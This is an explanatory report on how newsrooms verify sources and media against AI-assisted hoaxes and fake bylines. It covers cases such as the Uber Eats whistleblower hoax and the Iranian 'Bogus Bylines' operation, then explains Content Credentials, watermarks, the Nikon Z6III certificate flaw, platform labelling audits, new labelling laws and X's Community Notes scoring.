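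Readers who can't repeat an analysis can still check whether it reports facts that don't suit its conclusion. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* examined another video of the missiles at Minab. The video shows an impact seen in earlier footage, but from a different direction, which supported Bellingcat's earlier findings. Bellingcat also reported that someone had added annotations, that a few frames were out of order, and that the video left out the northern part of the base, where the school stands. It asked Iran's foreign ministry why only part of the strike was visible.

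## How newsrooms check people as well as pictures

Editors can check a picture of a street against a map, but much of what reaches a newsroom cannot be checked this way. To judge an internal memo, a quotation from an expert or an essay about somebody's children, an editor usually has to find out who supplied it and how they would know.

### What used to make a person hard to fake

Reporters who receive a tip try to find out whether the source was in a position to know, then look for a second source with no connection to the first. They compare a leaked document with genuine ones and ask the organisation concerned to comment. Editors look up an unfamiliar expert's job and earlier interviews. Freelancers send a pitch, a short proposal for an article, with links to their published work. Some magazines also employ fact-checkers, who contact the people quoted in an article before it appears.

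Some of these steps worked mainly because inventing a person took a lot of effort.

| What arrives | What used to take a faker days | What is still hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| A tip | A staff badge and a detailed, consistent story | A colleague whom the reporter finds independently |
| A document | Many pages of plausible technical detail | The habits of a real company, as a former employee knows them |
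| An expert's comment | Fluent answers and a professional profile | A call put through by the expert's university or employer |
| A freelancer's pitch | A proposal tailored to the magazine, with past articles | Interviewees who answer the phone and remember the interview |

A faker can now use a chatbot to quickly produce most of the items in the middle column. The evidence in the last column mostly comes from people the newsroom finds itself, so a faker has little chance to prepare it.

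### The food-delivery whistleblower

In early January 2026, a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted what looked like a confession from a software engineer at a food delivery company. The writer said the company gave drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who seemed to need money most. The post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it drew more than 36 million views on X. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, contacted the writer, who replied within nine minutes, according to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*.

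The source first sent a photograph of an Uber Eats staff badge with the name obscured. The next morning, the source sent an 18-page technical report full of charts and formulas, with "Confidential" across every page. Newton admits it was convincing at first. For most of Newton's career, such a document would have seemed credible largely because nobody would take so long to make one just to trick a reporter.

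Several things then raised doubts. The source made spelling mistakes that were not in the original post. The report supported every claim in the post, including one about evading regulators that did not belong in a paper on software design. When Newton asked whether a current or former colleague could help explain the report, the source answered, "Not really."

That refusal was weak evidence of a hoax, because a genuine whistleblower might also refuse, to protect colleagues. If, to use invented figures, 70% of genuine sources and 95% of hoaxers would refuse, a hoaxer would be only about 1.4 times as likely to refuse as a genuine source.

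The badge was more revealing. Google's image tools add an invisible mark to their pictures, and Gemini detected one when Newton uploaded the badge, indicating that Google AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. Finding no mark would have proved little, since the source could have used another company's generator. An employee who had used Google's tools to blur the name on a real badge might conceivably have got the same result. But when Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the source wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and later deleted the account they had been using to talk.

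A former engineer at a ride-hailing company then read the report and found mistakes in it. The engineer said that such companies describe their experiments in short, narrow documents and do not write down plans to exploit people. This evidence did not depend on the badge. Uber Eats and DoorDash also denied the allegations, though a guilty company might have done the same.

Newton thinks no good reporter would have published the story based on one document and an unknown source, but many would have spent time investigating it. Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton that this wasted time is itself a harm, and that Russian influence operations deliberately swamp journalists with false leads. Requiring a second source also did not help the millions of people who had already read the post on Reddit.

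### The freelancer "Margaux Blanchard"

On 7 May 2025, *Wired* published a feature by a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard about couples who marry inside video games such as Minecraft. The pitch suited the magazine, and the writer responded promptly to editing notes. The people quoted do not seem to exist, including an officiant in Chicago who supposedly specialised in online weddings.

*Wired* has been unusually open about its mistakes in publishing an ‘AI-written’ article. Tobitt describes them in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, a report for the trade publication Press Gazette. The article did not get a proper fact-check or an edit by a more senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both. Editors became suspicious only after publication, when the writer could not supply enough information for the payment system and insisted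 on PayPal or a cheque. One editor ran the article through two AI detectors, and both classified it as probably written by a human. *Wired* withdrew it about two weeks after publication, once its research desk had looked into the details.

The note that replaced the article gave no reason except that the article did not meet editorial standards. Blanchard was therefore free to keep pitching, and offered a story to City AM Magazine in July and another to the new publication Dispatch in August. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* that at least six publications had printed work under the name by then. Each article made the next pitch more credible. One editor had turned Blanchard down after noticing that the writer's name was pasted over other people's on two academic papers, but later admitted that bylines in well-known publications might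 have been persuasive.

Blanchard pitched Dispatch a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where people supposedly learned to investigate deaths. Dispatch's editor, Jacob Furedi, could find no trace of the town. Blanchard replied that it did not advertise itself and mentioned public records requests. Furedi asked to see them, but Blanchard ignored the question in the next reply. A chatbot can explain in seconds why a town is missing from the internet, but a records request should leave correspondence with a public agency that an editor can check.

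Another editor exposed Blanchard by accident. While rejecting a vague pitch, the editor made up an example of the kind of person a good article might feature. Blanchard replied with a reporting plan that included an interview with that person. An honest reporter would hardly ever do that, so planting a made-up detail could be a strong test, but deceiving honest contributors would be a bad way to start working with them.

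Business Insider removed two of Blanchard's personal essays within hours of hearing from Press Gazette. A wider review followed, and *The fake writers behind those pulled Business Insider essays* (Roush, 2025) reports 34 withdrawn essays. One author, "Tim Stevensen", wrote of two daughters and a son in one essay and of "sons" in another four months later. The Daily Beast found that a photograph supposedly showing Stevensen with his daughters had appeared months earlier in a London newspaper, which had received it from a man with a different name. Editors could have found both problems in minutes by reading the author's earlier essay and running a reverse image search.

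Nobody has established who Blanchard was. Tobitt (2025) reports in *AI hoaxer, a fake X account and the case of Margaux Blanchard* that a known hoaxer claimed responsibility, but in a post tagged "satire" and "fiction".

### Real names, false quotations

A web search exposes an invented person more easily than an invented quotation from a real one. In 2025, Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto online magazine The Local, put out an open call for stories about health care privatisation. He received many pitches from around the world, including a promising one from "Victoria Goldiee". He looked into Goldiee's past work and found made-up quotations attributed to real people, according to WUWM's *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*. An editor has to contact the people quoted to catch this kind of fabrication.

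A real reporter can still quote a fake expert. Earlier in 2025, Press Gazette found that major news outlets had quoted "experts" who sent AI-written answers through services that connect journalists with sources. They had no real expertise in the subjects, and some may have used false names. The companies behind them got publicity and sometimes a link, which helps a website rank higher in search results.

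An impostor can also pass off a real journalist's record as their own. In June 2026, *Science* published an article that an impostor had written, with heavy use of AI, under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British journalist. Checking the past articles listed in the pitch would have made it more convincing, because Williams really had written them. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* reports that the editors at *Science* and the people interviewed had communicated with the impostor only by email. Other editors who had received suspicious pitches alerted the real Williams, who posted a warning on LinkedIn, and *Science* withdrew the article three months after publishing it. Emailing Williams at an address on her own website, instead of the one in the pitch, would probably have exposed the impostor.

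The article was accurate and had passed fact-checking, but readers did not know who was responsible for its facts. Williams wondered how many editors now avoided that name.

### Seven invented authors and nearly 100 articles

Influence campaigns exploit the same weakness. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iran-based operation it called Bogus Bylines, which pitched articles about the US-Iran conflict under seven invented names. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 of the operation's articles, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. Accounts differ on how many outlets ran them, from about a dozen to at least 20. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

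According to Mina (2026), in *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, the operators worked in four steps:

1. They gave ChatGPT an English draft and a particular outlet's submission guidelines.
2. ChatGPT assessed how well the draft fitted and suggested changes.
3. The operators approved the changes and asked for a covering email to the editor.
4. They backed up the names with biographies, social media profiles and earlier articles.

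An editor who searched for "Michael Harrison" could have found a writer on Medium, X and Facebook. The same operators were behind all of these profiles, so they counted as one piece of evidence. A more careful search would have helped, because location information on the accounts of "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American, pointed to Iran. The name Michael Harrison had also surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

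One Hoskins column appeared in the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida. Its publisher, David Adlerstein, saw no need to check the author because the column came from PeaceVoice, a small organisation that had supplied the paper with articles for years. PeaceVoice had not noticed the deception. An editor can run a portrait through OpenAI's public checking tool in about a minute. Сизов (2026), in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях*, a Ukrainian account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting, says the tool identified the author's portrait as made with the company's own software.

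NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found campaigns aimed at established outlets seemed to reach more people than those using fake social media accounts. The Iranian operators' social media comments got few views or replies.

OpenAI could see the Persian instructions the operators gave ChatGPT, but editors could not. Newsrooms therefore learned of the deception from OpenAI, whose product had helped create it. If a similar operation ran a model on its own computers, no supplier would have a record of its instructions.

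### What newsrooms have changed

Most public evidence about new checks comes from individual editors and short statements. Few newsrooms have published a full procedure, perhaps partly because doing so would help impostors.

| Measure | How far newsrooms have adopted it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Video or voice call | Undark and The Tyee asked for one after suspicious pitches; no rule for every writer | A real person can front for someone else |
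| Payment and identity details | *Wired*'s payment system already required them | Forged documents, or outlets that accept looser methods |
| Identification from interviewees | An editor at Digital Frontier began asking for it before the magazine closed | Vulnerable interviewees may refuse |
| Searching for the people quoted | Advised by a magazine editor; *Wired* looked closely only after publication | Real people with invented quotations |
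| Fact-check and senior edit for new writers | *Wired*'s stated standard | Staff skip it when busy |
| AI rules for contributors | Undark requires agreement; PeaceVoice tightened its ban; The Local adopted a policy | Dishonest writers agree and carry on |

Other changes are vaguer. In a memo quoted in *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025), Business Insider's editor-in-chief told staff, without giving details, that the site had "bolstered" its verification protocols. Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor removed the Iranian articles and were still reviewing their procedures in October 2026. Press Gazette reports that many journalists now take extra steps before quoting an expert, but gives no count.

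Calls work best when editors use them to test what a writer knows about the pitch. Undark, a science magazine, received an elaborate pitch about low-scoring recruits in the Vietnam War and eventually persuaded the writer to speak to its editors, but she did not know the material in her own pitch. Willingness to appear is not much of a test, since a writer whom The Tyee (2026), a Canadian news site, found suspicious agreed to a video call when asked.

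A job interview at The Markup (2026), which investigates technology, gives a good example of what to ask. The applicant said he lived in Morrisville, North Carolina, and that it felt freezing there that day, when the temperature was 82°F (28°C). The interviewer then sent a screenshot to a publication that had supposedly employed him, and its staff said he was not the person they had hired. The applicant could have looked up the weather during the call, but he couldn't have changed what a former colleague remembered.

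Neither test would have exposed the Russian operation that OpenAI described in the same report. The operation recruited people in Latin America to do research for a fake institute, apparently without telling them who was behind it. These researchers could answer every question honestly and show genuine passports.

Payment checks have similar limits. City AM Magazine's editor, Steve Dinneen, traced a supposedly American freelancer called Joseph Wales to a man in Nairobi, Wilson Kaharua. Kaharua had received his pay partly in cryptocurrency and partly through a PayPal account in the false name, using a fake driving licence bought online. He also paid $3.99 a month for a US phone number.

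Most rules on generated pictures predate these cases. The Associated Press's August 2023 guidance forbids staff from using generative AI to add or remove anything in a news photograph. It allows an AI-generated picture that is the subject of a story, if the picture is clearly labeled. Such rules apply to an agency's own staff, but the fake author portraits came from outside the staff.

Corrections take little effort, and specific ones help other newsrooms. Furedi would have learned nothing about invented interviewees from *Wired*'s first note in May, but editors could learn what to look for from its explanation in August. Platformer went further and published the whole forged report, so readers could examine it themselves.

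### Whether showing the work earns trust

Some editors hope that readers will trust a story more if they can see how journalists verified it. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Karlsson, Clerwall and Nord (2014), in *You Ain't Seen Nothing Yet*, showed 1,320 people in Sweden news articles with or without features such as links and corrections. The features made almost no difference to how credible people found the articles or their source.

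The Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin had more success with a box explaining why and how journalists had reported a story. It tested the box with *USA Today* and the *Tennessean*, a newspaper in Nashville. People who saw it rated the news organisation higher on 11 of 12 qualities related to trust. An explanation written for one story may be easier to notice than a few extra links.

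Disclosing the use of AI tends to lower trust in a news organisation. In *“Or They Could Just Not Use It?”*, Toff and Simon (2023) showed 1,483 Americans AI-generated news articles, some of them labelled as such. The label lowered trust by about half a point on an 11-point scale, although readers did not judge the labelled articles less accurate or fair. Most of the loss disappeared when the label came with a list of the sources used.

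Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. People assumed AI had done all the work without supervision, so a newsroom that used it only for a first draft would do better to say so.

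Honest newsrooms therefore lose some trust when they disclose their use of AI, while dishonest ones can leave the label off. GIJN's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* describes a company that bought dozens of legitimate publications and ran thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas. After the news site Futurism asked about them, the company admitted the names did not belong to real people but kept publishing AI-generated stories, some credited to an "editorial team".

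The experiments also measured how much people trusted a story, not whether it deserved their trust. A publisher with invented reporters could add a box claiming careful research as easily as a good newspaper could. Lists of sources are more useful than general assurances because readers, or at least rival journalists, can check them.

### Anonymous sources and newsrooms with few staff

Stricter identity checks can drive away the people a newsroom most needs to hear from. The hoaxer who contacted Platformer complained that other news organisations wanted more personal information than was safe to give, and an engineer with a real secret might have said the same. Journalists often deal with this by learning a source's name and withholding it from readers, but the source then has to trust the reporter to keep the notes secure and resist a court order to reveal the name.

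A reporter can sometimes check the claim instead of the person. If two employees the reporter found without the source's help describe the same scoring system, the source's name matters much less. This is harder when only three people know a secret, because asking about it may reveal who talked. It also doesn't help with an opinion column or a personal essay, where readers rely heavily on who the author is. Newsrooms therefore have good reason to demand more identification from a columnist than from a whistleblower.

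The main obstacle for small newsrooms is time. Naked Politics, a British site for young readers, paid £75 for its Blanchard article. If an editor's time cost £20 an hour, spending two hours contacting the people quoted would have added £40, more than half the fee. The site's founder, Banseka Kayembe, said that limited resources make such checks increasingly difficult for smaller outlets.

Newsrooms can save time by waiting until they have a shortlist before checking writers. Dinneen received about 300 responses to one call for ideas. Talking to every writer for 15 minutes would take 75 hours, while talking to only the ten most promising would take two and a half. Someone still has to read all 300 responses, however, and Dinneen was tired by then and didn't notice the problem with the Wales pitch until around the third email.

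The easiest response is to stop considering strangers. Dinneen says the number of bad pitches pushes editors back towards writers they already know, and expects the lack of new voices to become a problem. Brendan Maher, features editor at *Nature*, told Columbia Journalism Review that he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him, and that this hurts junior people most. A beginner has no former editor to vouch for them, and in some countries a writer may have ordinary reasons for preferring PayPal to a bank transfer. A newsroom could let such writers prove themselves with a short paid assignment and recordings of their interviews, if it can spare someone to listen to the recordings.

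## Signed files and watermarks: recording where media came from

Most checks begin when somebody doubts an item, and by then the evidence of its origin may be gone. Signed files and watermarks record that evidence when someone makes or edits the item. Six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing Content Credentials in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which oversees the standard, lists hundreds of members, including camera makers and AI companies.

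### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose that a press photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera computes the picture's hash, the short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Nobody knows a practical way to make another picture with the same one.
2. The camera puts the hash in a manifest, a list of facts that can include the time, the camera model and, if the photographer wants, the location.
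3. The camera signs the manifest. It holds a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the private key could have made it.
4. The camera attaches a certificate, in which an issuer vouches that the public key belongs to, say, a Nikon camera.
5. An editor crops and brightens the picture. The editing software computes a new hash, lists the changes, links them to the camera's manifest and signs this new entry with its own key.
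6. A reader opens the picture in a checking tool. The tool recomputes the hash, tests the signatures, and looks up the certificates' issuers on a list of trusted ones.

Web browsers rely on similar certificates when they show a padlock beside an address, as heise online's *Photo news* explains.

After the crop, the published picture no longer matches the hash that the camera signed, so the reader has to trust that the editing software recorded its changes accurately. The manifest can include a small copy of the original, which would reveal a large change, but checking the details independently requires the photographer's file.

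### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that a particular signer attested to the file's history and that nobody has changed the file since. The signed date would expose many old pictures that people pass off as new. The record would also help an agency photographer accused of using AI, since it can link the published version to a capture by a real camera.

A signed record of a photo's origin can't prove that the scene was genuine or the caption true. The photographer may have staged the scene or set the camera's clock wrong. Someone can also photograph a screen displaying an AI-generated picture, and the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. Some Sony cameras store depth information to help detect this, because a screen is flat. In a refund dispute, a signed picture of a cracked cup shows that someone photographed a cracked cup, but it may not be the cup the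 merchant sent.

A file with a valid record can also be AI-generated. The Washington Post's test video, made with OpenAI's generator Sora, carried a valid record containing the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

### Why a missing record proves little

Content Credentials are easy to lose by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which Sora's download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them. A screenshot is also a new file with no history. Most cameras and phones in use have never signed a picture.

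Suppose a share *a* of genuine photographs reach the reader with their capture record intact, and no fakes do. A fake is then 1/(1 − *a*) times as likely as a genuine photograph to arrive without a record. The table applies this ratio to a collection in which 10% of pictures are fake.

| Genuine pictures that arrive with a record | How much likelier a missing record is for a fake | Pictures without a record that are fake |
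|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 10.5% |
| 50% | 2 times | 18% |
| 95% | 20 times | 69% |

If *a*, the share of camera pictures that reach readers with their records intact, is 5%, readers can infer almost nothing from a missing record. Reaching 95% would require nearly every camera to sign its pictures and nearly every program and website that handles them to preserve the records. If 80% of cameras signed but only half of the pictures passed through sites that kept the records, *a* would be 40%.

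Even at 95%, almost a third of the pictures without a record would be genuine.

### Watermarks: marking what generators make

A capture record helps authenticate a real photograph, while a watermark identifies something that a generator produced. Google's SynthID makes tiny, invisible changes throughout a picture that a detector can find. Because the mark is in the pixels rather than in data attached to the file, it can survive a screenshot or compression that would destroy a Content Credentials record. But it carries much less information than the record and can't list who edited the picture or how.

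The two methods can work together. A watermark can contain an identifier that a checking tool can use to find a stored copy of the signed record, even after a website has stripped the record from the file.

A text watermark changes which words a model chooses. In a simple scheme, a secret key marks half of the possible next words as favoured at each step, and the model chooses those more often when several words would fit. An unmarked 200-word text contains about 100 favoured words. If a text of that length contains 130, the watermark is clear, because fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would contain that many by chance. A 20-word review with the same proportion, 13 favoured words, is weak evidence, because about 13% of unmarked reviews that short would contain at least as many. SynthID's text watermark is more elaborate but uses the same principle, and rewriting a passage weakens the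 mark.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text written by Claude, and that experts rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

A detected watermark is usually strong evidence that somebody used a particular company's tool, as with the Uber Eats badge sent to Platformer, but a missing one proves little because other generators may use different marks or none. Companies are reducing this problem by sharing the technology. According to AI Productivity, OpenAI announced on 19 May 2026 that it was expanding its use of SynthID and Content Credentials and opening a public checking tool. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners in Google's work on transparency.

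Determined attackers can often remove hidden marks, and sometimes forge them. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photograph could add a forged mark to make it look AI-generated. Elmas cites research by Yao and Juarez in which attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time when the attacker knew how the detector worked. But they studied fingerprints, the traces that a generator leaves unintentionally, so their results are only indirect evidence about watermarks designed to resist removal.

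### Cameras that sign, and Nikon's revoked certificates

In October 2023 Leica released the M11-P, the first camera with Content Credentials built in, and Sony has since added signing to several professional models. Google brought the technology to a mainstream phone in 2025 with the Pixel 10, whose camera app signs every photograph by default. In March 2024 BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, began attaching records to some of its pictures and videos to show readers how the team had checked them. This works even for footage filmed on a phone that couldn't sign files.

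Nikon had planned to test signing with news agencies before a general release, and added it to the Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a serious flaw. The camera could combine several images, including one from a camera without signing enabled, and sign the result as if it had captured the whole picture itself. The cryptography worked correctly, but the camera applied it to an image that it should not have signed.

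Nikon suspended the service. Later that month it told users it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* points out that fixing the camera's software would not have been enough, because pictures the camera had already signed wrongly would still have passed the checks.

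Revocation only works if checking tools look for it. Heise online reported that Adam Horshack, who discovered the flaw, showed that some checking sites still accepted the false pictures. A reader could therefore get opposite answers about the same file from two tools, even though both had calculated the hash and signature correctly.

Honest photographers lost evidence too, because Nikon said that the records on affected images no longer counted as proof of provenance, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. A signed photo of a news event taken with the feature in its first week would have been no better as evidence than an unsigned one. The photographer would still have needed the original file and other witnesses.

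### What platforms do with the records

A record of where media came from is of little use if a platform deletes it. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with valid Content Credentials to eight large social platforms, using the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in an "Altered or synthetic content" note that appeared when they opened the full description.

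Several of these companies had promised more. In May 2024, TikTok said it would automatically label AI content made elsewhere if the file carried Content Credentials (Fortune, 2024). That October, YouTube introduced a "Captured with a camera" label for authentic footage, but creators had to follow a careful workflow to qualify, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024).

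Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran a larger audit in the same month as the Post's test. It published 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no others, and Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

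The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, appeared by May 2026 and found better results than the first. It used more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. Whether a file was labelled could depend on which device Indicator used to upload it. The generators were also part of the problem, since Meta did not appear to attach Content Credentials to pictures from its own AI site, although it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

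Partial labelling can mislead people who assume that unlabelled pictures are real. Suppose that 30 of every 100 pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels a third of those. Of the 90 pictures without a label, 20, or 22%, are AI-made. The true figure would probably be higher, because Indicator tested tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, while someone trying to deceive can choose one that doesn't mark its output.

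Brendan Quinn, who heads the International Press Telecommunications Council, a news standards body, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA immediately but lack the will. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main promoters, said in 2025 that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. Internal use could help a platform's moderators catch fakes, but it does not help a forum member or journalist who downloads the picture.

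### What the law requires

Governments have begun to turn these voluntary promises into duties.

| Place | Date of application | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | AI services and platforms | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file's metadata; platforms check uploads for them |
| European Union | 2 August 2026 for new AI systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Companies that provide generators | Mark images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them |
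| European Union | 2 August 2026 | People and organisations that use AI to publish | Clearly label deepfakes and AI text on matters of public interest |
| California | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September | Companies that provide generators | Embed a hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, and offer a free checking tool |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect and display provenance records, and not knowingly strip them |
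| California | 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed a record by default in newly produced models |

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes China's rules as the only nationwide ones that strictly require labels on AI content of every kind in any public online space. A platform that finds no hidden label but detects signs of AI must mark the item as suspected AI. This catches more fakes, but it also mislabels some genuine posts, because detectors produce false positives. The rules also seem to do little about private disputes. The customer who claimed that live crabs had arrived dead sent fabricated videos two months after the rules took effect.

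The European Union gave providers of older systems a four-month grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Providers don't have to mark output when AI only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. Publishers can also leave AI text unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so a newspaper that edits an AI-written draft may not have to tell its readers.

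The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that a voluntary code gives companies a recognised way to comply with the law. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least part of it, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Midjourney and xAI, which both make popular image generators, were not on the Commission's list of signatories. They must still obey the law but may choose how to comply.

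California's law originally applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. An amendment signed on 30 September 2026 removed that threshold and took effect immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The hidden disclosure must now also indicate whether AI created or altered the item. Cropping, resizing and colour changes don't count as alterations. The distinction between creating and altering could matter in a case like the Uber Eats badge, where a genuine employee might have used an AI tool only to hide a name.

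The same amendment dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. Europe's marking duty also concerns machine-readable signals. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects that a company can comply fully while a friend who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing about where it came from. California's platform rules should partly address this in January by requiring large sites to show people what the hidden record contains.

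Those rules leave out many of the communities that most need them. As passed, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) applies them to social media, file-sharing services, mass messaging and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. A hunting forum's classified pages are probably too small. A marketplace such as Etsy doesn't clearly belong to any of the four categories, although capture records would make its rule on unaltered photographs easier to enforce. A later amendment, the California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), lets platforms offer the record as a separate download. Its April version also forbade them to knowingly strip the record from files that users download.

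Each violation carries a penalty of $5,000 a day, so one that continued for a year would cost about $1.8 million. That would be a significant sum for a small company, but it might not be for a large platform unless courts count many violations at once.

None of these laws can recall software that people already have. From January 2027, California bars sites that host downloadable models from knowingly offering ones that don't mark their output, but a scammer who saved such a model in 2025 can keep using it.

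### The case for signing, and three objections

Signed records, unlike inspections of a picture for flaws, don't become less reliable as generators improve. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, argues that people need tools to identify AI media as it becomes more photorealistic. Software can also check signatures almost instantly. At a broadcaster such as Deutsche Welle, which receives far more agency pictures than its staff could trace, software could pick out those with a valid capture record and leave journalists to examine some of the rest. Newsrooms would still need to check their sources, since a dishonest photographer's pictures can also have valid capture records.

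Privacy is the most serious objection for people who film soldiers or police. Fortune reported that creators can remain anonymous when they use Content Credentials. But a time, a place and an unusual camera may be enough to identify someone, and two pictures signed with the same key evidently came from the same device. Google's Pixel phones avoid this by using a new key for every photograph. Nikon's users had to register an account to get a certificate, so the company could have records that a court might demand.

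California's 2025 law distinguishes provenance data that can identify a person from general data about a device or system. But its definition of personal provenance data excludes anything inside a digital signature, and the law bars large platforms from stripping signatures. A newspaper would want its name to stay attached to its work, but a witness whose software had signed a video in their name might discover the danger of being identified only after posting it. The 2026 amendment generally bars AI companies' checking tools from displaying personal information without consent, but anyone can inspect a file with other software.

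Signing also excludes people. Nikon's service required a recent camera model and an online account, and was not available everywhere. California's requirement for manufacturers covers only devices first produced for sale in 2028 or later. If everyone started with a phone that could not sign files, and each year a quarter of those who still had one switched to a phone that could, 32% would still be without signing after four years. Many of them would be poorer or live in places where wars and abuses happen.

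People whose pictures lack records could be worse off as the system succeeds. When few pictures have records, nobody has much reason to distrust one without. If 95% of genuine pictures had them, a missing record would be real evidence of a fake, and honest people with old phones would come under suspicion. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at the Open University in Britain, told the Washington Post about a "potential dystopia" in which people mistrust all footage until something authenticates it.

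Investigators can reduce this unfairness by asking what records a particular witness could have supplied. If only 5% of phones in a town sign their pictures, a missing record should hardly change the odds that a picture from that town is fake, whatever the global average is. A platform that automatically ranks or filters millions of pictures is much less likely to make that allowance.

The remaining objection concerns who decides which issuers to trust. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all make AI media generators, sit on C2PA's steering committee. A small camera-app developer may struggle to meet the requirements for a recognised certificate, and a government could press an issuer to withdraw one from a news outlet that criticises it. Checking tools would then warn readers about the source of the outlet's pictures, even though the pictures had not been altered.

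Someone needs the power to remove an issuer. In 2011, browser makers dropped the Dutch company DigiNotar after an intruder used its systems to create false certificates for well-known websites, and the Nikon flaw warranted a similar response. C2PA doesn't require everyone to use the same list of trusted issuers, so a newsroom could add a local photographers' association it knows well. But most readers will rely on whichever issuers their phone or social platform accepts, so the companies that choose those defaults will have most of the control.

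## Crowd-written fact-checks on X and the arrival of AI note writers

Most pictures on social media have no signed record of their origin, and few readers have time to trace them. On X, formerly Twitter, the Community Notes programme lets a volunteer trace a picture once and add the result under the post for everyone. The programme began as a pilot in January 2021, and X admitted AI writers to it in September 2025. A year later, accounts run by X itself were writing more than half of the notes that readers saw.

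### From proposal to display

A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note explaining why and links to a source. At first only other contributors can see the note. They rate it "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the scoring software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. If the ratings meet X's conditions, the note appears beneath the post for everyone. Its status can change for two weeks, and then X locks it.

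A simple majority vote would let the larger or more motivated side decide. X's software instead tries to explain every rating as the sum of four terms, which it recalculates each hour:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is a constant for the whole system, i_u is how generous the rater generally is, and i_n is how helpful people find the note once everything else is accounted for. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, f_u, by the note's viewpoint, f_n, and is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The software picks the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, using no information about anyone's politics, so people who tend to rate alike get similar viewpoints. According to Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, these viewpoints line up closely with left and right.

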